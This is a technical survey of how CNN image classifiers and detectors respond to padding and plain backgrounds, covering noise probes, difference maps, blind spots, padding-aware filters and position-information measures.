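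A white constant input would activate the nine-weight filter, but an edge filter can stay inactive on every constant input and on nearly all noise. If the weights in each row are −0.41, 0 and 0.41 and the bias is still −5, the weighted sum is zero for every constant input, and noise activates the filter as rarely as it activates the nine-weight filter. An edge from black to white gives a weighted sum of 5.35 and activates the filter.

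### Choosing the noise

For noise averaging, the mean of the pixel distribution matters more than its shape. Uniform noise between 0 and 1, written directly into the network's input, has a mean of 0.5. Before the ReLU, the edge filter's average is 2.5 at the left border, 1 in the interior and −0.5 at the right border, the same as for a constant input of 0.5. Uniform noise from 0 to 255 in an image file has a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 1.26 in the red channel after ResNet-50's preprocessing. "Uniform noise" is therefore an incomplete description without the range and where the noise enters the pipeline. Gaussian noise has to be written directly into the network's input, because an image file would clip about 3% of the red values at black or white.

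Gaussian noise is the safest choice for reverse correlation, but fine-grained noise often produces weak responses. Simoncelli and colleagues describe a trade-off in which small pixels give low effective contrast and many dimensions, while large pixels give a coarse estimate of the filter. If the noise consists of uniform blocks of 3×3 pixels, the rarely active filter above fires on 4.8% of the patches that line up with a block. However, after the ReLU, a noise average would contain a grid that came from the input, because the weighted sum has a standard deviation of 3 on those patches but only 1.67 on patches that overlap four blocks. Shifting the blocks by a random amount in each image prevents this.

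Structured noise imitates real images. In *An efficient technique for revealing visual search strategies with classification images*, Tavassoli, van der Linde and colleagues studied how three people searched for simple shapes, using noise that is stronger at coarse scales than at fine ones. When Borji and Lin used Gabor noise based on each dataset's training images, template accuracy rose from 25.8% to 35.5% on MNIST but fell from 23.71% to 21.67% on CIFAR-10. They also briefly trained an image generator on MNIST to produce noise with faint digit shapes, and about 100 of these images were enough to produce templates. But if the noise contains faint threes, the generator as well as the classifier may have contributed to an average that looks like a three. One could check this by comparing the template with the average of all the generated images, and by repeating the test with a classifier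 trained on shuffled labels.

### Noise probes in 2025 and 2026

Reverse correlation is still a standard method for studying living cells. *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina* (2025) used it to map the receptive fields of retinal cells with random checkerboards, shown 40 times a second for 40 to 60 minutes, or about 96,000 to 144,000 patterns. The squares had only two brightness levels, so the noise was not spherically symmetric. Chichilnisky explains that such noise can still work if a cell's inputs respond slowly enough to add up many successive patterns, because the sums are then approximately Gaussian. This argument doesn't apply to a feedforward image classifier, which processes each image separately.

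Other recent studies add noise inside the network while it processes an ordinary image. *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks* (2025) added noise to the 3,380 units after the convolution in a small trained network and measured how much the output varied. *APEX* (2026) perturbed the activations of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A typical picture of a horse kept its label in most runs, but the label of an unusual one soon changed to "bird" or "airplane." These experiments measure how stable a response is, and every map still contains the image's content.

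Researchers can find padding artifacts without noise. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* found its unselective edge units using 88 sequences of moving gratings and flow patterns. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* argues that white noise is not automatically better than structured stimuli, because objects can quickly activate units that respond only to a combination of features. Controlled changes to the object can then show which features matter.

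## A single stimulus on a constant background

The stimulus in a simplified input, such as a traffic light or a white square, produces activity around its location in the filters that respond to it. Because the rest of the image is uniform, a researcher can follow this activity from layer to layer, or move the stimulus to see the effect of location alone.

### Subtracting the background

The recorded maps still contain the border patterns that the background produces by itself. To remove them, the researcher runs the network on the background alone and subtracts. If $A_c(i,j;x)$ is the activation of filter $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$ for image $x$, the difference map is

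$$D_c(i,j)=A_c(i,j;\,x_{\text{stimulus}})-A_c(i,j;\,x_{\text{background}}),$$

where the two images are identical except for the pixels that the stimulus covers.

In the first layer, before the ReLU, subtracting the response to the background alone cancels the bias and the padding, leaving the filter applied to the difference between the stimulus and the background it replaces. This result still depends on the background color. With ResNet-50's preprocessing, a white square differs from black by 4.37 in the red channel but from the dataset's mean color by only 2.25, so the red channel's contribution is almost twice as large on a black background.

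The ReLU adds another dependence. Suppose a stimulus raises a filter's sum by 3 wherever it lies. The difference after the ReLU depends on the sum that the background had already produced:

| Sum on the background alone | Sum with the stimulus | Difference before ReLU | Difference after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| −4 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

A new background color or a border artifact can move a filter from one row of this table to another. If padding lowers the background sum from 1 in the interior to −4 near the top of the map, the same object produces a difference of 3 in the interior and none near the top. The subtraction removes the artifact's pattern but does not remove its effect on the object's response. Difference maps for the same stimulus at several locations therefore show where the network's arithmetic weakens that response.

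A stimulus can also lower a filter's activation, so it is safer to average absolute differences over the filters than the differences themselves.

The difference map is also a check on the recording code. A patch of activity $m$ cells wide can affect a patch $m+2$ cells wide after one undilated 3×3 layer at stride 1, and $m+4$ after two. The difference must be zero outside that area unless a layer pools over the whole map. Nonzero values there often mean the network is still in training mode.

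### Nine copies of one stimulus

In their 2021 workshop paper, Alsallakh and colleagues gave DeepLab-V3, the street-scene network, an image of a stimulus on a constant background. The mean map of one late layer showed nine separate active areas, evenly spaced at a distance that matched the layer's dilation. A zero-valued input had produced parallel lines in the same layer.

The number nine follows from the dilated filter. With dilation $d$, weights $K(u,v)$ and a bias $b$, a 3×3 filter computes

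$$y(i,j)=b+\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1}K(u,v)\,x(i+du,\;j+dv).$$

Let the stimulus add 1 to a single input cell, at row $p$ and column $q$. An output cell changes only if one of its nine readings falls on that cell, which requires $i=p-du$ and $j=q-dv$. There are nine combinations of $u$ and $v$, so nine output cells change, each by the value of one weight. For a filter with the weights a to i, the changes are:

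```
filter       dilation 1       dilation 3

a b c        i h g            i . . h . . g
d e f        f e d            . . . . . . .
g h i        c b a            . . . . . . .
                              f . . e . . d
                              . . . . . . .
                              . . . . . . .
                              c . . b . . a
```

The weights appear rotated by 180 degrees because an output cell to the left of the stimulus multiplies it by a right-hand weight. An undilated filter produces the same nine values in adjacent cells, and dilation only spaces them out.

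A real stimulus usually activates more than one cell by the time it reaches a late layer. If the activated patch is $m$ cells wide, each copy is also $m$ cells wide, and the copies stay separate only when $m$ is smaller than $d$. When the stimulus is near the edge of the map, some copies fall outside it, leaving six along one side or four in a corner. A single filter may show fewer than nine copies after the ReLU because its negative weights lower the activation. Averaging over many filters can reveal all nine, since a weight that is negative in one filter may be positive in another.

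The published picture is a mean map without subtraction. The match in spacing is the main evidence that the dilated filter caused the copies. A small object can activate this layer at eight places where there is no object. Alsallakh and colleagues say this could influence how the network processes the stimulus. They did not test whether it caused any mislabeled pixels, and later layers could learn to combine the copies correctly.

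### The traffic light at every location

On the image of zeros, the detector's traffic-light score was lower in a band near the top. To find out whether the detector would miss a real light there, Alsallakh and colleagues looked for road scenes with a clearly visible light inside the band. In one such scene, the light received a score of 7%, far below the cutoff for reporting a detection. When they shifted the scene up or down, the score became high as soon as the light left the band.

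Shifting a scene moves everything in it and changes what lies along the edges of the picture. The researchers therefore ran the detector on baseline images, each with one traffic light at a different location, and mapped the score for each location. The detector failed when the light was inside the band. The band is a blind spot, a region where a detector gives a visible object a low score because of the object's location.

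The paper does not give the background color of these images, and the ReLU example shows that a different color could change the scores. But the blind spot probably does not depend on one particular background, because the failure also occurs in the road scene. The road scene shows that the fault affects real pictures, and the plain images show that location alone can cause it.

Alsallakh and colleagues then replaced zero padding with symmetric padding in the trained detector and repeated the test. The score map became much more even, and the detector found lights in the former blind spot and did noticeably better near the border. Because the weights were the same in both runs, the padding must have caused the difference.

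The scores still rose and fell at regular intervals, which the researchers attribute to the detector's anchors, the fixed points around which it proposes boxes. The anchors form a 45 by 80 grid, spaced about 16 pixels apart, so a light can lie on an anchor or between several. Lights near the right and bottom borders also remained difficult to detect, which the researchers attribute to uneven padding.

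The swap identifies a cause, but it does not measure how well the repaired detector performs. That detector kept the weights learned with zero padding, and the paper does not report its precision. In a separate experiment, the researchers retrained the detector with symmetric padding, following the original training procedure, and compared average precision. This metric combines the share of lights found with the share of reported lights that are real, over all score cutoffs. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box (the shared area divided by the total area the two cover) reaches a threshold.

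| Required overlap | Trained with zero padding | Trained with symmetric padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80.24% | 83.20% |
| 0.50 | 49.58% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 3.7% | 8.44% |
| 0.90 | 0.007% | 0.02% |

These thresholds are strict for small objects. For a light 8 pixels wide and 16 tall, a box of the right size shifted two pixels sideways has an overlap of 0.60. A three-pixel shift lowers the overlap to 0.45, so the box no longer counts at the 0.50 threshold.

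Retraining raised precision by 3.0 points at 0.20 and by 7.4 at 0.50. If it had only removed the blind spot, the newly detected lights should have raised both by similar amounts. Much of the gain at 0.50 therefore probably comes from better-placed boxes, which is consistent with the distorted boxes that the old detector proposed for the image of zeros. The paper gives one result per padding method, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

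### Tuning curves from drawn shapes

A researcher can hold a stimulus in place and vary one of its properties, such as size or orientation. Plotting a unit's response against that property gives a tuning curve, a standard tool in neuroscience.

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, applied the method to AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on ImageNet. They used 51 simple closed shapes from an earlier study of V4, an area in the middle stages of the monkey visual system. They showed each shape at up to eight rotations, for a total of 362 images. Each image was 227 by 227 pixels and contained one white shape, at most 32 pixels wide, on a black background.

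To summarize each unit's responses, the researchers fitted a model of boundary curvature. It predicts the response to a piece of outline from its curvature $q$ and its angle $\theta$ around the center of the shape:

$$r=k\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(q-\mu_q)^2}{2\sigma_q^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\theta-\mu_\theta)^2}{2\sigma_\theta^2}\right).$$

The two values of $\mu$ give the preferred curvature and angle, the two values of $\sigma$ give the tolerance around them, and $k$ sets the scale. One unit in the second convolutional layer preferred a sharp point at 135°, toward the upper left, with a tolerance of 23°. Turning the point by 45° would reduce the predicted response to about 15% of its maximum. The model's predictions for this unit correlated with its actual responses at 0.78.

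Two controls support the fits. Originally, 99% of the correlations were above 0.07, but after the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% were below it. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, only about 14% of the units had correlations above 0.5, and none reached the highest values in the trained network.

A good fit at one location did not guarantee the same preference at another. When the researchers moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit that preferred points still had an overall response of 87% of its maximum, but its ranking of the shapes barely correlated with its ranking at the center. In photographs, the unit responded most strongly to lines in one orientation and not specifically to the corners of objects, which helped explain the change. Preferences became more stable across locations in deeper layers of the trained network. They were much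 less stable in the untrained network, even though it had the same convolutions and pooling.

Pospisil and colleagues moved the stimulus within a single unit's receptive field, unlike in the blind-spot test. In a convolutional layer, another unit with the same weights lies at the stimulus's new location and would respond as the first one did, unless padding interferes. The traffic-light test checks for that interference. For the convolutional layers, Pospisil and colleagues tested only the unit at the center of each map, whose receptive field is at most 163 pixels wide. Padding cannot affect such a unit in a 227-pixel image, so the curves describe AlexNet's filters away from the border.

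The choice of shapes limits the results too. Across all layers, 13% of the units did not respond to any of the 362 images, and another 7% responded to only one. The researchers expected that black shapes on white would have revealed more units that prefer dark regions. They also compared shapes with 50,000 photographs, using the ten units per layer that best matched the curvature tuning seen in V4. In layers 2 to 4, the strongest photograph produced about twice the response of the best shape. The ratio was four to five in the next-to-last layers and more than eight in the final layer, so shape accounts for only part of what these deep units respond to.

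Other researchers have varied the shapes or the network. *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels, 2018) compares the responses of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 to abstract shapes with those of monkey nerve cells and with human judgments of similarity.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) studies one family of units in InceptionV1, another image classifier, that respond to curved lines. The researchers used synthetic images to vary a curve's radius, color, brightness and texture separately. The units tolerated a wide range of radii and were largely indifferent to the other three properties. Cammarata and colleagues consider these tests their most compelling evidence that the units respond to curves in general. Photographs would provide weaker evidence, because a change of color or texture in a photograph usually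 comes with a change of object.

By contrast, the responses of these units do depend on orientation. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) cites the angle of a curve as an example of a tuning dimension, a property of the stimulus that a group of units tracks. It notes that Cammarata and colleagues found this one by hand in several layers of InceptionV1. In the follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers set the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand. These detectors responded approximately as the trained units did to synthetic curves of many radii and orientations. Such a comparison tests an explanation of the weights more strictly than a list of preferred photographs does, because the explanation has to predict the full range of responses, including the weak ones.

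### The background can hide the border

The value of a plain background determines whether a network can detect the edge of the image. Kayhan and van Gemert designed a test to compare padding methods that shows how much this matters. A network learns to classify whether a red square is to the left or right of a green one. During training, both squares are in the upper half of the image when red is on the left and in the lower half when red is on the right, so the network can solve the task from vertical location alone. A second set of test images reverses this cue. A network that compares the squares should still succeed, while one that relies on vertical location should get nearly every answer wrong.

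The original test used a black background and favored full zero padding, which adds enough cells for the filter to cover every position where it touches at least one real pixel. A 3×3 filter needs two added cells on each side, so the map grows by two in height and width. *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* repeated the test on black and on gray, with ten trials for each condition. The table gives mean accuracies for full padding with four ways of filling the added cells.

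| Full padding with | Black, cue kept | Black, cue reversed | Gray, cue kept | Gray, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 89.24% | 89.24% | 100.00% | 4.77% |
| Circular values | 99.20% | 93.14% | 98.26% | 92.40% |
| Replicated values | 98.32% | 93.65% | 97.17% | 94.99% |
| Reflected values | 100.00% | 11.70% | 100.00% | 17.16% |

With zero padding, the two accuracies on black are identical, as expected if vertical location did not affect the answers. Black has the value zero in these images, so the padding continues the background without a visible frame, which removes the signal the test was meant to measure. On gray, the zeros form a dark frame around the picture, and the squares' distance from it shows which half they are in. Guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy of 4.77% means that the network followed the location almost every time.

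The researchers also moved both squares together toward the bottom of the image and recorded the answer at each step. The order of the squares stayed the same, so the answer should have too. With full zero padding, it changed at least once in 18% of the sequences on black and 97% on gray. Location therefore had some influence even on black, which comparing the two accuracies had not revealed. The answer changed in some sequences with every padding method, and also in a network without padding. *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* attributes this to receptive fields large enough to cover the whole image. It concludes that the test is unsuitable for measuring position information, but does not conclude that full padding cannot help. Its own measure instead compares padded maps with maps computed from a larger picture.

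These networks were trained on the squares themselves, so the percentages do not apply to a detector trained on photographs, but the confound does. A researcher studying a border artifact should include a background that differs from the padding value, which for many ImageNet classifiers is the mean color rather than black.

### Blank regions that look like objects

Plain regions can also mislead a network by their shape. A common way to test which parts of a photograph a classifier uses is to cover them and see whether the prediction changes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this method in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They divided each 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out some of the squares.

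As the number of black squares grew, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, among them "maze," "crossword puzzle" and "carton." It classified a photograph of a flatworm with randomly placed black squares as a crossword puzzle, which the pattern of squares resembled. The prediction often changed even when Jain and colleagues covered the least important areas first. Once they had covered a quarter of the picture, most of the new predictions had little connection to the original object. They call this missingness bias, because the network responds to the squares as if they were part of the scene.

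Filling the covered regions with the dataset's mean color, one random color per image or a random color for each pixel gave similar results. Blurring the regions reduced the bias, but a blurred region still contains information about what it replaces. Very large squares also had a weaker effect.

The bias can make an explanation depend on an arbitrary choice of fill color. LIME, a widely used explanation method, switches off regions of an image in many combinations to estimate how much each region contributes to the prediction. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colors. The top-ranked regions for different colors agreed hardly more than random rankings did.

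Retraining ResNet-50 on photographs with half of the squares blacked out made its predictions much more stable, but findings about the retrained network may not apply to the original. Researchers can instead use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process these as a set, so patches can be left out without putting anything in their place. A small transformer tested in this way usually kept its prediction or changed it to a related class. It was also much less sensitive than ResNet-50 to blacked-out patches, so part of the advantage comes from the network itself. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that removing pixels at random can change predictions more than removing them in an orderly way, because the random pattern may itself add misleading information.

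A simplified input does the reverse, keeping one object and replacing everything else, but it raises the same problem. If the researcher cuts a traffic light out of a photograph as a rectangle, its outline forms four sharp edges against the plain background. Subtracting the response to the background alone does not remove the response to these edges, because the background image does not contain them. The researcher can measure how much of the response the outline can produce without the light by moving a plain rectangle of the same size and average color through the same locations. Testing both on several backgrounds also shows whether a weak score depends on the location or on the color behind the object.

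## Whether the same patterns appear with natural images

Alsallakh and colleagues compared the traffic-light detector's maps for an image of zeros with its average maps over real road scenes and saw similar lines in both. They compared them by eye, in one network. Measuring the resemblance is harder because photographs differ between edge and center. The subject is usually near the middle, often with sky above and ground below, so a filter can respond differently near the border even if padding has no effect on it. A test on natural images has to separate the effects of padding from those of the picture's content.

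### Telling padding apart from ordinary edges

*Padding Aware Neurons* attempts this one filter at a time. The researchers ran a batch of photographs from Caltech101, a collection of object pictures, through three classifiers trained on ImageNet. They divided each filter's activations into five groups by position: the top row, the bottom row, the left column, the right column and the center. They then compared each border group with the center using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance,

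$$D=\max_x\,\bigl|F_{\text{border}}(x)-F_{\text{center}}(x)\bigr|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of a group's activations that are no higher than $x$. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if every border value lies above every center value, or below it. Most filters in ResNet-50 had small distances, with averages between 0.1 and 0.3 in the layers that the researchers plotted.

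An ordinary edge detector can still have a large distance between its left-column and center values. Suppose padding makes a filter produce 4 all along the left column of its map. In the center, the filter produces 0 at 90% of the cells and values spread evenly from 3 to 8 at the other 10%, where the photograph contains edges. No value in the left column is below 4, but 92% of the center values are, so the distance is 0.92. Yet the filter responds to the padding as it would to a fairly weak edge in the photograph.

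The researchers therefore repeat the comparison using only the highest center values, as many as there are cells in the border. In the example, these 56 values range from about 7 to 8. The second comparison tests only whether the border values are higher, and since they are all 4, the distance is 0. If the padding had produced 10 instead, the distance would be 1. When padding makes a filter's border values unusually low, the researchers use the lowest center values in the same way. They call a filter padding aware if at least one border has a distance above 0.5 in both the full and the truncated comparison. One ResNet-50 filter had a distance of 0.53 at the top border before truncation and 0 afterward, so they classified it as an edge detector.

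### How many filters respond to padding

The test covers convolutional filters larger than 1×1:

| Network | Padding-aware filters | Share of filters tested |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81 | 2.0% |
| MobileNetV3 | 138 | 2.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 58 | 1.7% |

The counts depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 instead of 0.5, ResNet-50 has 193 such filters. This suggests that sensitivity to padding varies gradually across filters.

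None of the three networks has a padding-aware filter in its first layer, probably because zero represents the dataset's mean color after preprocessing. The frame of padded zeros around a photograph is therefore often less distinct than the edges inside it. After a ReLU, zero is the lowest value a map can contain, so a frame of zeros stands out more.

In ResNet-50, 56 of the 81 filters are in three layers, each the next 3×3 layer after a strided one. The strided 3×3 layers contain only two of the filters. *Padding Aware Neurons* suggests that explicit border information gets lost or mixed with other signals as it passes through several layers, so the network has to detect the border again. The concentration after the strided layers would fit that explanation if halving the map causes this loss or mixing.

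Some of the concentration in deep layers may come from the test itself. With a 224-pixel image, ResNet-50's last three 3×3 layers, which contain 40 of the 81 filters, produce 7×7 maps. Each map has 7 cells along each border and 25 in the center, so truncation keeps the highest 28% of the center values, compared with 2% in a 56×56 map. The test therefore compares the border of a small map with less extreme center values, while using the same threshold. The paper also warns that the method becomes less reliable as maps shrink.

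The test misses other filters. One 3×3 filter in ResNet-50 responded distinctively in the second row from the top, where it cannot reach the padding. The response disappeared when the researchers switched the network to reflect padding, so the filter must have received the information from an earlier layer. The test did not count this filter because it treats the second row as part of the center. The lines that moved inward in the traffic-light detector are another example of the padding's effects spreading through the network. The counts therefore cover direct contact with the padding but not this spread.

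Photographic composition could also produce a false positive, especially since the objects in Caltech101 tend to be centered. Switching to reflect padding helps rule this out. With the same photographs, the border distributions became indistinguishable from the center distributions in the two padding-aware filters that the paper plots, so the zero padding must have caused the earlier difference.

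Composition may still influence which borders the filters respond to. Of ResNet-50's 81 filters, 32 respond only to the bottom border, 10 only to the top, 8 only to the left and 10 only to the right. In GoogLeNet, 24 respond only to the bottom and 7 only to the top. The paper's breakdown for MobileNetV3 adds up to 193 filters instead of 138, so its proportions are uncertain. Training on horizontally mirrored images, a common practice, would make left and right equivalent but not top and bottom. Uneven padding cannot explain the preference for the bottom, because in PyTorch it leaves the zeros at the top and left.

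### Changing the padding of 81 filters

To find out whether these filters matter to the classifier, the researchers gave ResNet-50's 81 padding-aware filters reflect padding and left the other filters with zeros. As a control, they changed the same number of randomly chosen filters in the same layers. They ran each version on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs without retraining it and calculated, for each class $c$,

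$$R_c=\frac{\sum_i p_i^{\text{changed}}(c)}{\sum_i p_i^{\text{original}}(c)},$$

where $p_i(c)$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $c$ for photograph $i$. The paper calls this ratio the class odds, although it compares average probabilities. A ratio below 1 means that the class loses probability when the filters no longer receive zeros.

The ratio was 0.91 for "drum," "muzzle" and "packet," and 1.10 for "cheetah." It fell by more than 5% for 111 classes, only one of them an animal, the English foxhound. It rose by more than 5% for 99 classes, all but five of them specific kinds of animal. Most classes hardly changed in the control, which is good evidence that the test found filters with an unusual role.

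The division between animals and objects remains unexplained. The researchers suggest that animal photographs may be better framed, which keeps the subject away from the padding, or that the network uses the border as a reference point to memorize difficult training images. They tested neither idea. When they applied reflect padding to every filter in the network, the ratios moved further but the division disappeared, perhaps because such a large change disturbs every layer.

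Few individual predictions changed. Among the 5,000 photographs whose class scores moved most, the two versions gave different labels for only 67, or 1.3%. The 30 most affected photographs each kept its label, which was wrong in both versions. A class average can shift without changing many labels, because a photograph whose probability for "drum" falls from 0.80 to 0.73 is still classified as a drum.

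The figure of 67 covers only the 5,000 photographs whose class scores changed most, ranked by the sum of the absolute changes in all 1,000 scores. At the 5,000th photograph this sum was about 4, or 0.004 per class on average. In the control, only 13 photographs reached a sum of 4. The ranking did not take into account how close the two leading classes were, so some of the remaining 45,000 labels may also have changed.

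The small effect on labels is consistent with the traffic-light detector's blind spot. ResNet-50 averages its final maps over all positions before it chooses a class, whereas the detector scores each location separately. Alsallakh and colleagues also point out that the main objects in ImageNet photographs are mostly away from the border.

*Padding Aware Neurons* warns that a single row of zeros anywhere in an image would trigger these filters, but it doesn't test this. There is reason to doubt it, because by the paper's own counts none of the filters is in the first layer, and a row of zeros in the image generally does not remain a row of zeros after the first convolution.

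### Comparing padding with the real surroundings

Another way to remove the effect of composition is to show the network the same picture with and without artificial padding. *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* does this with 480 satellite images of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. The researchers ran a crop from each image through the network twice, once with the usual padding and once with its true surroundings, so that filters at the edge received values computed from real neighboring pixels. Any difference between the two resulting maps must come from the padding.

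The two maps have to line up before they can be compared. When a strided layer uses padding only at the top and left, the centers of its filter positions shift half a cell toward that corner. This shift is 0.5 pixels in ResNet-50's first layer and doubles at each later strided layer. For a 224-pixel image, the five shifts add up to 0.5 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15.5 pixels, close to the 16-pixel correction the researchers used. Without the correction, the comparison produces a checkerboard unrelated to the content of the padding.

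For layer $k$, let $\hat F_k$ be the map with artificial padding and $F_k^{\dagger}$ the map with real surroundings. The researchers average the absolute difference over the images and then over positions, and divide by the variation within the padded map:

$$\mathrm{SNR}_k=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\;\mathbb{E}_n\bigl|F_k^{\dagger}(i,j)-\hat F_k(i,j)\bigr|}{\operatorname{sd}_{i,j}\,\hat F_k(i,j)}.$$

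A score of 0 means that the padding makes no difference. For each padding mode, the researchers trained five ResNet-50s on ImageNet. The scores near the end of the network were:

| Padding | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Circular | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Reflect | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Replicate | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Random values matched to nearby activations | 0.03 | 0.66 |

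The scores varied little between the five networks, with standard deviations of 0.03 or less. The researchers also measured the scores every ten epochs (passes through the training images) and found that they rose steeply in the first ten. They conclude that networks learn to build a fixed position pattern and that the padding mode matters much less.

If reflect padding leaves a pattern almost as strong as that of zeros, an average over noise images should show it, but Alsallakh and colleagues obtained nearly uniform noise maps with mirror and circular padding. The two methods measure different things, which may explain the apparent conflict.

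### Why absolute differences overstate the pattern

*Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* defines its pattern as the part of the difference that does not depend on the image. It argues that the rest behaves like random noise and averages out over enough images. This is true of signed differences, because positive and negative values cancel, but not of absolute differences, which are never negative.

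Suppose a padded cell always holds 5, while the real neighbor is 3 in half of the images and 7 in the other half. The signed differences average 0, so there is no fixed error, but the absolute differences average 2 however many images the researcher adds.

More generally, write the difference at one position for image $n$ as $p+r_n$, where $p$ is the fixed pattern and $r_n$ is a random part with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The signed average approaches $p$. If $p=0$ and the random part is Gaussian, the absolute average approaches

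$$\mathbb{E}|r_n|=\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80\,\sigma.$$

With $\sigma=1$, the two averages compare as follows:

| Fixed pattern | Signed average | Absolute average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.02 |

The absolute average is a good measure of the fixed pattern only when the pattern is much larger than the random part. Otherwise it mainly measures how much the padding differs from the real surroundings in individual images. Reflect padding could therefore score 0.70 and still leave almost no pattern in an average over noise. The random padding in the last row of the ResNet-50 table, for example, has no fixed value, yet its score is only slightly lower than the others.

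The rise during training also has two possible explanations. Networks may learn to build a fixed pattern, or their late layers may become more sensitive to any wrong value at the border. An absolute average increases in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

The shape of the pattern is also ambiguous in this way. In the trained networks, the difference was generally largest in the corners, and the paper describes the reason as unknown. A 3×3 filter covers five padded cells at a corner and three along a side, so more of its input is a guess at a corner. The absolute difference would therefore tend to be larger there even without a fixed pattern.

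A better measure, which the researchers could have computed from the pairs of maps they already had, would average the signed differences for each filter before taking absolute values. With 480 images, the random part of that average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{480}$, or about $0.05\,\sigma$, so a fixed pattern of size $0.2\,\sigma$ would be clearly visible.

Even with this change, the result would apply most directly to satellite images. Because these images have no top or bottom in the photographic sense, their composition cannot imitate a padding effect, but they also cannot show how padding interacts with framing. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing*, which also used satellite images, predicts that zero padding will be more useful when neighboring values are less alike, because zeros mark the edge clearly. Scores on the satellite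 metric also cannot be compared across architectures or depths, a limitation its developers acknowledge.

### A position signal that photographs and blank images share

Islam and colleagues trained a position readout on 10,533 photographs, which allows a more direct comparison of natural and artificial images. If padding marked position differently in photographs, this readout should fail on the artificial images.

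The readout did not fail. The table extends the earlier rank correlations for left-to-right position to noise images and to VGG-16 networks trained to find the most noticeable object in a picture or to label every pixel.

| Network and training task | Photographs | Black | White | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, classification | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| VGG-16, classification | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
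| VGG-16, noticeable objects | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| VGG-16, labeling every pixel | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A readout given only the raw pixels of the noise input scored 0.00, so here too the signal came from the network. The VGG-16 networks trained on the other two tasks carry a clearer position signal than the classifier does, which may be because both tasks require an answer for each location.

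The content of a photograph still disturbs the position signal. When Islam and colleagues mapped the errors over individual photographs, the largest were on a face, a person, a cat, an airplane and a vase. The interference was strongest with ResNet. So a constant input shows the position signal more clearly than a photograph does, but it doesn't show how objects weaken or distort that signal.

Padding appears to be the main source of the position information. When the researchers removed the padding from the trained VGG-16, the correlation on photographs fell from 0.74 to 0.38. The readout on raw pixels scored 0.01 without padding, 0.27 with one ring of zeros and 0.40 with two. Alsallakh and colleagues suggest that uneven padding may partly explain how networks encode position, since the image sizes in such studies cause it. This is possible for ResNet-152, but VGG-16 uses its padding evenly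 at 224 pixels, the size in this experiment, so a network can encode position without uneven padding.

The score of 0.38 without padding is hard to reconcile with the claim by Islam and colleagues (2021) that a lack of padding prevents the network from encoding position. The remaining correlation could come from image content, or from chance, since training the readout introduces variation.

*Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* objects mainly to that variation. The researchers repeated the readout on five networks for each padding mode, training it to reproduce a bright spot that fades outward from the center. For trained ResNet-50s, the mean correlation was 0.33 with zero padding and 0.35 with replicate padding, but the standard deviations were 0.20 and 0.21. They found similar variation when they retrained the readout on the same network.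 For VGG-19 without any padding, the mean was 0.00 and the standard deviation 0.22. With so much variation, a single readout can show a moderate correlation where there is no position signal.

They also point out that a better reconstruction of the target does not necessarily mean a stronger signal in the network, and that a readout without padding gives less weight to the border, where much of the signal lies. They report that training lowered the readout's score for zero-padded VGG-19 from 0.52 to 0.14, while their own score rose from 0.07 to 1.23, and they take this as evidence against the readout. But their own score cannot separate a fixed pattern from wrong guesses, so the disagreement does not show which score is right.

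The objection rules out fine comparisons, such as VGG-16's 0.74 on photographs against 0.59 on noise. It is less of a problem for ResNet-152, whose correlations were 0.93 to 0.99 on all four kinds of image, compared with almost 0 for raw pixels. But Islam and colleagues give only one value for each condition, and the repetition found much lower correlations with ResNet-50 and VGG-19. The networks and test images differed, so it is unclear why the correlations were lower. Repeating the original ResNet-152 test with several readouts would be an obvious check.

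### Border artifacts in a model of mouse vision

The unselective units in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* show how such an artifact can affect research unrelated to padding. The January 2026 study examined a model that predicts the activity of nerve cells in a mouse's visual cortex from video. The model's developers had trained it on natural video, and the researchers wanted to know whether its internal units behave like real nerve cells.

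The unselective units formed a large group in the eighth of the ten convolutional layers in the model's first stage, but they disappeared when the researchers sampled only the central regions of the feature maps. The mouse retina has no such group, and in the cortex, cells with low selectivity are mixed with more selective ones rather than forming a separate cluster. The group could therefore have been mistaken for a real difference between the model and a brain.

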